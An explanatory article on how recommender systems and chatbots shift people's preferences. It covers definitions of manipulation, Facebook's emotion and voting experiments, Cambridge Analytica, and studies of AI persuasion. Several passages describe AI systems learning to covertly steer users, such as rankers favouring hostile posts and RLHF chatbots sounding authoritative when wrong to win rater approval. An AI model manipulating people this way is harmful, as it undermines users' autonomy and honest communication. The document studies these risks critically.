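# Deliberate manipulation and unintended preference drift in AI systems

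## Two ways an AI system can change what people want

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show a person, and in what order. A chatbot is software that answers questions and holds conversations. Both influence the people who use them, mostly in ways that are harmless or welcome, such as when a feed shows someone a concert listing or a chatbot explains a tax form. But some of this influence changes people's opinions and desires in ways they never asked for and might object to if they were aware of it.

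An AI system can change what people want through deliberate manipulation or emergent preference drift. In deliberate manipulation, a government, an advertiser, a platform owner or even the AI system itself aims to change people's views or wants, by hidden means or by means that bypass their judgment. In emergent preference drift, nobody aims at the change. Engineers build a system to win clicks or good ratings, and the system changes its users as a by-product. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped guide, makes a similar distinction between the malicious use of AI-generated content to manipulate people and unintentional harms, such as dependence on AI.

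### How feeds and chatbots work

When someone opens a social media app, the recommender selects a few dozen posts from thousands of candidates. For each candidate, a model uses records of what people did with earlier posts to estimate how likely this person is to click, like, reply or keep watching. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company's staff have chosen (a reply might count five times as much as a like), adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by score. If the system serves to maximize measured use, such as clicks, watch time, likes or return visits, it is an engagement optimizer.

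Chatbots can reach a similar result through a different kind of training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, mostly from the internet. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers or pick the better of two, and the developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model until it produces answers that the second scores highly. RLHF rewards approval, which a chatbot can get with an answer that is correct or one that only sounds correct. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests this as a possible reason why chatbots so often sounded authoritative when they were wrong, since the confident tone may have fooled the raters.

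### Behaviour, belief and preference

Suppose a woman clicks on a post about a politician. The click is behaviour. She comes away thinking that he took bribes, which is a belief. A month later she can't stand him and wants his party to lose, which is a preference. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) defines a preference broadly as any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking something.

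Nobody can observe preferences directly. People can state them, for instance by rating an answer, or reveal them through what they do. Recommender systems mostly use revealed preferences, which are unreliable because people also click on things they wish they hadn't.

Franklin and colleagues point out that an AI system and its user influence each other. The system estimates what someone likes and changes what it shows them, which changes what they do and, in turn, what they like. (Researchers call it auto-induced distributional shift when a system's outputs alter the data it later learns from.) The argument by Franklin and colleagues shows that a system can change preferences by learning them, but not how large the effect is, so their conclusion that AI systems do this is a little too strong. They add that a preference that shifts today may not show up in behaviour until much later, say at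 an election, so anyone who monitors only behaviour could miss it.

### One feed, two causes

A hypothetical platform shows each reader 100 posts a day, 10 of them hostile political posts. Its ranking model can't distinguish hostile political posts from polite ones and predicts, on average, a 4% chance of a click for both. All weights are 1, so the average hostile post scores 0.04 × 1 = 0.04.

Now the owner wants voters to be angrier at the other party, and tells an engineer to set the weight on hostile political posts to 1.5. Their score becomes 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.06, and the feed shows the reader 20 hostile posts a day instead of 10. We call this the owner-set feed.

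In the second case, there is no scheming owner, and the weights stay at 1. Engineers retrain the model on a new month of clicks, and the improved model separates hostile posts from polite ones because readers have been clicking more on the hostile ones. Its estimate for a hostile post is 6%, so the score is 0.06 × 1 = 0.06, and 20 hostile posts again reach the reader. Readers of this click-trained feed see the same posts in the same order as readers of the scheming owner's feed.

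Something like the click-trained version may have happened on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues note that recommender companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, which is consistent with their rankers having learned to favour such material. This doesn't prove it, because what people choose to write and share could also explain part of the material's spread.

Suppose that after three months the average reader's dislike of the other party has risen from 60 to 65 on a 100-point scale. Among similar readers whose feed stayed at 10 hostile posts, it rose from 60 to 62. The system therefore caused only three of the five points, and this part is called the induced preference shift. Its size depends on the comparison. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender should mean random posts, newest posts first, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all.

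### Incentive, intent, covertness, harm

Carroll and colleagues say that existing definitions of manipulation are based on four factors. They wanted to know how an AI system might manipulate people without its designers intending it, so the click-trained feed is the kind of case they were interested in.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of what the system's choices affect. The incentives depend largely on how far ahead the reward extends. If training counts only the next click, a system that ranks posts has an incentive to show posts that people will click on now. If training counts clicks over the coming year, and angry readers click more, the system has an incentive to make readers angry.

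An incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it if it has too little data or training or gets stuck on a mediocre strategy. An incentive isn't necessary either, since an untrained system with random settings could, by chance, behave in a maximally manipulative way. This second case is too unlikely to matter much in practice, and Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant part of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn.

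Carroll and colleagues use a functional definition of intent, under which a system intends a behaviour if an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition implies nothing about consciousness or moral status, and it does not absolve the designers of responsibility. Under one test they review, by their co-author Henry Ashton, a system intends a result when it had other options, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. By that test, the click ranker intends clicks but not the three points of extra dislike, which it neither observes nor predicts.

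If hostile posts still drew clicks but left readers calm, the click ranker would show just as many of them, while the owner would no longer have a reason to use the 1.5.

There is no agreed way to measure intent in a real system. Dropping intent from the definition of manipulation would avoid this problem, but it would also make a system count as a manipulator if it did something covert and harmful once while trying actions at random.

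Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it, but they can't say in general what people have to be unaware of. For example, it is unclear whether readers need to know only that an algorithm ranks the feed, or also how the engineers trained it. The staff who run the click-trained feed may be as unaware of its effect as the readers are. Surveys are of limited help because asking people whether a system influenced them makes them more likely to say yes.

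Harm is the most political of the four. Switching organ donation from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia. Some would call that a benefit and others a slight to autonomy. People would also disagree about whether the three points of dislike are a harm. If the other party really is corrupt, many would say that the readers had learned something.

### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

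The two feeds are similar in how covert they are and how much harm they do. Intent is harder to judge, and philosophers disagree about how much of it manipulation requires.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the strictest of three well-known answers. It defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly, by exploiting weak points in how they decide. Persuasion openly offers reasons and coercion openly removes options, whereas people usually discover manipulation afterwards, if at all, and feel played. The owner-set feed counts as manipulation if the owner doesn't disclose the weight and the posts work by provoking people. The click-trained feed doesn't count, because the company at most manipulates readers into clicking and doesn't intend the change in their politics.

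The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a lower bar for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) quotes her view that it is enough to aim at getting someone to do what one wants, with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". The manipulator need not be aware of the aim. The entry also gives Kate Manne's example of Joan, who showers neglectful relatives with extravagant gifts that make them feel guilty. This seems manipulative, although Joan never consciously intends it. Someone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intent could reply that Joan isn't manipulating anyone. By Baron's standard, the company behind the click-trained feed has the aim, since it wants clicks. Whether it was reckless depends on what it knew about the risks.

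Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, moves the test to the influencer's attitude to reasons. On his definition someone manipulates when two conditions hold:

- They aim for another person to do, think or feel something, through some method.
- They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk applies this test to app notifications. If the designers wanted engagement, and so would have sent the notifications even if they gave users no reason to open the app, the notifications are manipulative. The click-trained feed is manipulative for the same reason, and so is the owner-set feed as described. But if the owner instead boosted posts because they contained good evidence of corruption, and would drop them otherwise, she would not be manipulating anyone by Klenk's test, even if she kept the weight secret.

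Klenk also denies that manipulation has to be hidden. One of his cases is Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours emotionally activating posts and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She ends up more resentful of the left anyway. If manipulation had to be hidden, Klenk argues, recognising it would end it, and the natural policy would be to educate the public and leave the perpetrators alone. Susser and colleagues suspect that overt cases are usually failed attempts at covert ones. That explanation fits a clumsy salesman but not Marianne, who is influenced even though she knows what the radicals are doing.

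On Klenk's view, a great deal of ordinary selling is manipulation. He accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He has since replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the older word suggested laziness, and many manipulators are painstaking.

Baron and Klenk both relax the requirement about means, but they still require an aim. For the click-trained feed, that aim is clicks. So even on their broader definitions, the company manipulates people to get clicks, and the three-point shift in dislike is a side effect. Calling the shift itself manipulation requires going further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, and it lists some options. One could drop the requirement of intent altogether, say that machines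 manipulate in a looser sense, or trace the fault to a designer who did not take enough care.

### From purpose to negligence

Criminal lawyers have long distinguished degrees of intent. The *Model Penal Code*, an American template for criminal statutes, names four states of mind, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) ranks them from most to least culpable. The ranking mattered to Borden because he faced a 15-year minimum sentence that applies to people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, and the court held that an offence requiring only recklessness does not count as one. The definitions below follow Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, as The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* and SCOTUSblog report it.

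| State of mind | Meaning | On the invented platform |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person consciously desires the result | The owner sets the weight to make readers angrier |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Executives have solid experiments showing the three-point shift and keep the ranker |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Staff warn that hostility may rise, and the company launches without testing |
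| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk but was not | Nobody checks, though a competent team would have |

"Deliberate" and "emergent" are the ends of this scale, with other cases in between. A company can move along it without changing the software. Suppose it launches the click-trained ranker in January, when it is negligent at worst. In March an analyst circulates a memo documenting the shift in users' preferences. If the ranker is still running in June, this is knowing tolerance, which means keeping an optimizer in place after learning that it has harmful effects nobody originally intended. The scale fits individuals better than firms, since the analyst may know what the chief executive doesn't. Laws on AI also differ over whether intent matters or only effect.

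### Five questions for any case

1. What changed in people: behaviour, beliefs or preferences?
2. What caused the change?
3. Who foresaw it?
4. Who meant it?
5. What would stop it?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the next. A survey can detect the three points of extra dislike without showing what caused them. A record of the 1.5 weight in the company's code identifies a cause, but the owner might have set it for some innocent reason, and only emails or testimony would show otherwise. Setting the weight back to 1 fixes the owner-set feed. The weight on the click-trained feed is already 1, so the staff would have to overrule the model's estimates or have the ranker maximize something other than clicks, and they would probably lose some clicks either way.

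## Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some cheerful posts from the news feeds of one group of users and some gloomy posts from those of another, to see whether the users would write differently. They did, but only slightly. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the result in the journal PNAS as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, and a public controversy followed over whether a company may try to change people's moods without telling them.

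Adam Kramer was a data scientist at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University. Emotional contagion means catching a feeling from someone else. Psychologists had seen it happen face to face, but they didn't know whether reading someone's words was enough to cause it, and some suspected that reading friends' good news made people feel worse.

### A week of missing posts

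The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. The software Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. For each person in the positivity-reduced group, every positive post had a chance of being omitted when the feed loaded, fixed for that person at between 10% and 90%. The same method was applied to negative posts in the negativity-reduced group. Kramer later said, in a public post that FutureFive Australia reproduced, that nobody's posts were "hidden", since they stayed on friends' own pages and could appear the next time the feed loaded.

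Each treated group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so a user who lost 10% of positive posts lost 4.68% of the feed, as did the matching control user. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something that week, and the researchers counted the emotional words among the 122 million words they wrote.

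| Posts withheld | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, and the largest effect here is 0.02, a tenth of that. If word use followed a bell curve, a d of 0.02 would mean that a random control user had a 50.6% chance of writing more positively than a random user from the positivity-reduced group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

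The printed d of 0.001 looks like a mistake. For two groups of equal size, d is about 2t/√df, where t is the test statistic and df the degrees of freedom. The published t of 2.71 and df of about 310,000 give a d of 0.01, ten times the printed figure. The same formula reproduces the other three printed values. An effect of 0.01 is still tiny, but the authors used the 0.001 figure when they argued that their findings mattered.

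Withholding posts had a larger effect on how much people wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. An engagement optimizer rewarded for how much people write could therefore learn to favour positive posts, and any effect on mood would be unintended.

### What a word count can measure

Kramer and his co-authors inferred feelings from word counts. Robinson Meyer (2014) reported in The Atlantic, in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, that John Grohol, founder of the website Psych Central, objected that LIWC counts a positive word in "I am not happy".

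Later studies compared word counts with what people said about their own feelings. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users, which means that word counts accounted for 1% to 4% of the variation in how people felt. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies that asked young adults how they felt throughout the day. The emotion words in their Facebook posts neither predicted their answers nor were predicted by them. Human judges who read the same posts, however, could predict how the writers felt.

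If the errors in measuring mood are random, they mostly cancel out over 155,000 people, so a poor measure of one person's mood can still detect a shift in a group's average. But removing posts from people's feeds may have changed how they wrote without changing how they felt. Someone whose feed is full of bad news might hold back a holiday photo out of tact, and many people copy the tone around them.

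Kramer and his co-authors had already replied to the second possibility in their paper. People who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words, which they said mimicry alone couldn't explain. But Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, noticed that removing posts with one emotion from a feed raises the share of posts with the other. If a feed has 46.8% positive, 22.4% negative and 30.8% neutral posts, and half of the positive ones are removed, negative posts make up 22.4/76.6, or 29%, of what is left, so a user who copies the feed will sound more negative. (Some posts contain both positive and negative words, which complicates the calculation, and Kramer told Panger that he didn't know how many.) Panger concluded that the experiment could not settle whether Facebook was good or bad for people's well-being. Asking users how they felt would have been a better test.

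Other researchers have studied contagion without altering anyone's feed. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) compared what Twitter users had read with what they then wrote, a method they chose partly because of the ethical objections to Facebook's experiment. Both studies support the idea that emotional expression spreads online, but, as with the Facebook study, it is difficult to infer what people felt from what they posted.

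### Small effects on many people

Pew Research Center's *Facebook’s experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014) pointed out that in a sample this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant. About 620,000 people wrote the 122 million words, roughly 200 each. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand, so the average user in the positivity-reduced group wrote 0.2 fewer positive words that week, or about 30,000 fewer across the whole group.

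Kramer and his co-authors replied to this kind of objection that even their smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across all of Facebook in early 2013. This isn't very persuasive, because a fifth of a word per person adds up to a large total across a billion people even if nobody was hurt, and it may be that nobody was.

A small average effect on mood matters more if people below some threshold are at risk of serious harm. Suppose a gloomier feed lowered everyone's mood by 0.02 standard deviations, moods followed a bell curve, and the lowest 5% of people were at risk. The share below that threshold would rise from 5% to about 5.2%, or some 200,000 more people on a platform with 100 million users. *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* (Goel, 2014) quotes a post in which the privacy activist Lauren Weinstein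 raised this kind of concern, wondering whether the study had killed anyone. There is no evidence that it did, and nobody has shown that moods moved as much as word counts, as the calculation assumes.

### What the researchers were trying to do

On the Model Penal Code's scale, the change to the feed was purposeful, but the change in mood is harder to classify. Kramer wrote that the goal "was never to upset anyone", and the design partly supports him. Half of the treated users saw fewer negative posts, and the team was testing rival predictions about how moods would shift, so they were more interested in learning the result than in producing a particular one. Still, they must have known that one of the treatments might make people feel worse. That would be reckless if the risk was substantial, but it probably wasn't for a week of slightly gloomier feeds.

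Facebook had more than one motive for the experiment. In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer, then the company's chief technology officer, said that it wanted to check the claim that friends' positive posts made people feel bad. Kramer gave the same reason and added that the team was concerned that friends' negativity might keep people away from the site. The law professor James Grimmelmann paraphrased the aim more harshly as "We wanted to see if we could make you feel bad without you noticing." That was unfair, because half of the experiment removed negative posts, but he was right that users didn't notice. Kramer and his coauthors reported that people caught emotions "without their awareness".

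### The argument over consent

Facebook gave users no specific notice of the experiment. Kramer and his co-authors wrote that the study was consistent with the Data Use Policy, which all users accept when they join, and that accepting it constituted informed consent. But Kashmir Hill of Forbes found that the policy in force in January 2012 did not mention research, a word Facebook added that May.

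American universities normally have an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, that vets research on people. Cornell's board decided that it had nothing to review, because Hancock had worked only with results from an experiment that Facebook had already run. The paper, however, credits all three authors, including Hancock, with designing the research. In July 2014, PNAS published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human subjects. But he was concerned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal stood by its decision to publish.

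A better defense of the experiment than users' agreement to Facebook's terms was that the company changed what feeds showed all the time. In 2014, a user's feed typically showed about 300 of roughly 1,500 available items, and every adjustment to the ranking changed which 300. Yarkoni's *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* argued that any risk the study added was tiny compared with the risk of using Facebook at all, and that large companies ran thousands of similar experiments every day.

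Michelle Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, made the point more general with the example of a chief executive who wants her employees to save more for retirement. She has a hunch that it would help to tell them what colleagues of their own age are saving. Nobody would object if she sent everyone the new letter, or if she sent everyone the old one. If both are acceptable, Meyer argued, then so is sending each to half the staff at random, and only the random version shows which works. She calls the contrary intuition the A/B illusion. (Researchers dispute how general this intuition is. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, defended it against a team that had reproduced the original result but not its extensions to other scenarios.)

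Meyer's argument covers only low-risk tests of how a company's practices affect the people subject to them. She also thought that the researchers should have sought outside review and told the users afterwards. Debriefing would not have made the results less accurate, since the data had already been collected, so the need for unbiased results doesn't justify failing to tell users. Her comparison also raises a problem for Facebook, not only for its critics. If a week of altered feeds deserved ethical review, it is hard to see why a permanent ranking change that nobody tests for its effect on mood should be exempt.

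Later in 2014 Facebook introduced stricter review for research on emotions. Schroepfer said the review panel was made up of senior researchers and staff from engineering, legal, privacy and policy. Meyer argued that review boards work better with outsiders on them, because insiders share the company's perspective.

### The 61-million-person voting experiment

Facebook had already run a larger experiment on voting, which is easier to verify than mood. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, it divided every adult American who opened the site into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of the feed that encouraged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political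 mobilization*, which Kramer also co-authored, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the faces than among those who saw no message. The version without faces made no difference. The researchers calculated the number of extra votes by multiplying 0.0039 by the 6.3 million matched users and dividing by 0.40, because their records covered states with about 40% of registered voters. This gave about 60,000 extra votes. They estimated that close friends of people who saw the message cast another 280,000, for a total of 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population.

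The method is cautious in one way, since it assumes that the message had no effect on anyone the researchers couldn't match. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.17 points, so the direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from 9,000 to 114,000 votes. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and found a smaller effect of 0.24 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.44. Because Facebook had grown, they estimated that the message produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends.

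Facebook showed or withheld the 2010 message at random, so there is no obvious reason to think the message favoured either party. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagined a partisan version in The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*. Facebook can predict users' politics from the pages they like, so its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could show the message only to people likely to support the candidate he prefers. Zittrain called this digital gerrymandering.

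Suppose Facebook did this in a state where two million of its users support that candidate. Using the 2012 estimate, the prompt would bring out 0.0024 × 2,000,000 = 4,800 extra supporters. Using the bottom of the confidence interval, it would bring out 600. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. An election has a real threshold, and turnout doesn't have to be inferred from word counts.

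More recently, *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, published in March 2026, tested voting reminders in a simulated Facebook feed. The number of people who had heard of an upcoming special election rose from 55 to 131 among the 267 in the experimental group, and from 44 to 50 in a control group of the same size. Reminders can evidently make people aware of an election, but the real experiments are better evidence of whether they get people to vote.

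These studies show that Facebook could change what users wrote and whether they voted, and could measure the effect to a fraction of a percentage point. They don't show that it ever favoured a party. This is latent steering capacity, the ability of whoever controls a system to bias it, whether or not they have done so. Its use would be hard to detect from outside. Recipients could see the voting message in 2010, and they could in Zittrain's scenario too, but the people with most reason to complain would be those who never received it. They would have nothing to compare their feeds with, and only Facebook would know how it had chosen the recipients.

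## Cambridge Analytica and psychographic targeting

Cambridge Analytica was a political consulting firm that claimed it could work out voters' personalities from their online data and sway them with messages tailored to those personalities. Marketers call this psychographic targeting. The firm belonged to the British group SCL, and its clients included Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. It closed in 2018, soon after a former employee, Christopher Wylie, revealed that it had bought data from the profiles of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook's own experiments had measured small effects precisely, but nobody has measured whether Cambridge Analytica influenced voters, though there is plenty of evidence that it meant to.

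### From a quiz to a voter file

In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sent Parliament its final account of the Cambridge Analytica affair. ICO staff had examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to reconstruct what the firm did.

1. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, built a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife. About 300,000 people used it, and it combined a personality quiz with access to their Facebook data, including the pages they had "liked".
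2. Facebook then allowed apps to collect data about a user's friends too, unless the friends had restricted this in their privacy settings. By Facebook's estimate, the app collected data on up to 87 million people, or about 290 for every person who used it.
3. Kogan had both quiz answers and likes for the app's users, so he could model which likes went with which traits. He then used the model to predict the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz.
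4. Kogan's company, Global Science Research, sold data to SCL. The two firms used names, dates of birth and locations to match it to SCL's files on about 30 million registered US voters. A voter's entry could then include an address, an age, a likely party, a voting record and a predicted personality.
5. SCL computed further scores from these entries, such as how partisan someone was, and grouped similar voters together as possible targets for political adverts. A Canadian firm, AggregateIQ, placed adverts on Facebook for SCL's clients.

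Facebook had a chance to stop this early. In April 2014 it reduced the data that apps could collect about friends, but let existing apps keep their access for another year. In May, Kogan asked to keep his access beyond that year for research. Facebook refused because the request broke its terms, but it left the app running. About four weeks later, Kogan's company signed the contract to sell the data. Facebook learned of the sale in December 2015, when The Guardian reported it, and asked for the data to be deleted. It did not tell the affected users until 2018.

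### What the firm claimed and what investigators found

| Claim | What the ICO found |
|---|---|
| "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans" | Probably an exaggeration, since the amount of data varied greatly from person to person |
| A special method for reading and swaying voters | Mostly free, widely used software, with no sign of proprietary technology |
| Accurate predictions about individuals | Some success on the people in the training data, but probably much less on anyone else |
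| Complete deletion of Kogan's Facebook data, as SCL certified in April 2017 | Staff deleted data in 2016 and again in 2017, but were unsure how well it had worked |

The ICO listed some of the datasets that SCL held in September 2015. Someone who appeared in all of them would have had about 4,100 data points, 3,000 of them from a single consumer database. The psychological data covered 30 million people, fewer than a fifth of those in the voter files, with ten data points each. SCL's staff doubted the accuracy of the predictions, and some worried that the company's publicity didn't match its work.

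The ICO could not determine whether any campaign used Kogan's data, or which parts of it, although it suspected that the 2016 presidential campaign did. It ruled out the popular story that Kogan's data on US voters helped the campaign for Brexit. The firm appears to have done limited work for Leave.EU, a pro-Brexit group, but this involved analysing the membership data of UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the EU, not Facebook data. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, published in 2024, still lists the firm as involved in the campaign of Vote Leave, a different group.

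The ICO's account also has gaps. Several senior figures refused interviews, and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. The US Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that it couldn't obtain the firm's internal communications because the British authorities had seized them. When a House of Commons committee asked Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, about this, she said the senators had never asked her office for the evidence.

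### How much likes reveal

Kogan's method resembled one that Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel had published in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). They collected the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, many of whom had also taken a personality test. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each page, reduced its tens of thousands of columns to 100 that captured the main patterns, and used those to predict each trait by regression.

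Likes predicted politics well. Given a random Democrat and a random Republican, the model identified which was which 85% of the time. The Big Five personality traits were harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and tested scores was 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.30 for conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* repeats a later finding that an algorithm with 300 of someone's likes can predict their personality more accurately than their spouse can. This is less impressive than it sounds, because spouses' ratings agree only moderately with people's own answers.

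If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 between predicted and actual extraversion lets a campaign correctly sort about 63% of people into the more and less extraverted halves of the population, compared with 50% by chance. The other 37% would get the message meant for the opposite type. If a matched message helps as much as a mismatched one hurts, the campaign gets 63 − 37 = 26% of the gain it would get from knowing everyone's personality perfectly. Facebook likes predict party well, but American campaigns often know a voter's party already, because many states record it when people register to vote.

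### Do matched adverts work?

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known evidence that adverts work better when matched to personality. It reports three experiments with real Facebook adverts, which reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook doesn't let advertisers select extraverts or introverts, so the researchers targeted people who liked pages that one group or the other tends to like. They showed British women adverts for a beauty retailer, some written for extraverts and some for introverts. The other two experiments advertised a crossword app and a simple video game. Across the three experiments, matched adverts drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones.

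The beauty adverts reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. If half the women saw a matched advert and those adverts sold 50% more, the matched adverts would have led to 234 purchases and the others to 156, a difference of 78 among about three million women. That might please a retailer, but it is little evidence about whether an advert can change someone's vote, since buying cosmetics doesn't require giving up a political loyalty.

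In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic problem: nobody had assigned the women to adverts at random. When someone opens Facebook, the advertisers targeting that person compete in an automatic auction. Roughly speaking, Facebook multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated probability that the person will do what the advertiser wants, adds a score for the advert's quality, and shows the advert with the highest total. Two adverts with the same target audience can therefore reach different people.

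Suppose two adverts for make-up target the same million women, each with a budget to reach 100,000 of them. Facebook's system learns that the first does well with women under 30 and shows it mostly to them. If younger women buy more make-up anyway, the women who see the first advert will buy more even if its wording persuades nobody.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right that matching had some effect, but its size is uncertain without random assignment. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* treats the differences in buying as indirect evidence that the personality predictions were good. This overstates the evidence if some of the difference came from the delivery system.

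### An optimizer between the campaign and the voter

The same delivery system helped determine who saw ads from Cambridge Analytica's clients. Suppose a campaign can afford to reach only 100,000 of the million voters it has scored as anxious and undecided. Facebook chooses which 100,000 see the ad. If the campaign has asked for clicks, Facebook favours people who are likely to click, many of whom may have already made up their minds.

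For *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2021), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought political adverts on Facebook with the same targeting and budgets. Facebook delivered Democratic adverts disproportionately to liberals and Republican ones to conservatives, and it charged more to reach people on the other side. This didn't require anyone at Facebook to favour a party, because the system was predicting which adverts people would respond to, and politics affects those responses.

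A psychographic campaign involves both deliberate and unintended influence. The consultants choose the message and the audience, and an optimizer with no political aim then selects who in that audience sees it. The campaign's plans show only its intended audience, so finding out whom it reached requires the platform's delivery records.

### Later tests of political targeting

Randomized survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because the researchers decide who sees what. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested many adverts about US policy and trained a model to pick the most persuasive one for each type of person. They then compared this targeting with simpler strategies on new participants. When all the adverts concerned the same policy, targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average. But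 the advantage appeared mainly on one of two policies, and targeting by several characteristics worked no better than targeting by one, which casts some doubt on the value of collecting thousands of data points per voter.

Language models can cheaply write a different message for every reader, which Cambridge Analytica could not do. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) tested messages that GPT-4 tailored using political and demographic facts about each reader. GPT-4's messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones did no better than its best untargeted message. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that how developers trained and prompted a chatbot affected its persuasiveness more than personalization did.

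Studies of personality matching give more favourable results, although they mostly measure people's opinions of an advert. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) tested iPhone adverts that AI wrote for different personalities. People who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion said they would pay $33 more for the phone after seeing the advert written for extraverts, but no one had to buy one. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated political adverts that matched their personality as slightly more persuasive.

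Telling people that they are being targeted doesn't seem to help much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports experiments in which matched political adverts kept their advantage even when people had received a warning. This fits Klenk's view that manipulation can work even when people notice it, and it is a problem for disclosure rules that rely on labels.

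*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (January 2026) concludes that online campaigns to discourage particular groups from voting probably reduce those groups' turnout. It points out that studies reporting only average effects can miss effects on the people a campaign targets. If adverts cut turnout by two percentage points among 5% of the electorate and affect nobody else, overall turnout falls by only 0.1 points. Shortly before the ICO published its letter, Channel 4 News reported that Trump's 2016 campaign tried to deter Black Americans from voting. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that had questioned the ICO complained that the letter ignored this.

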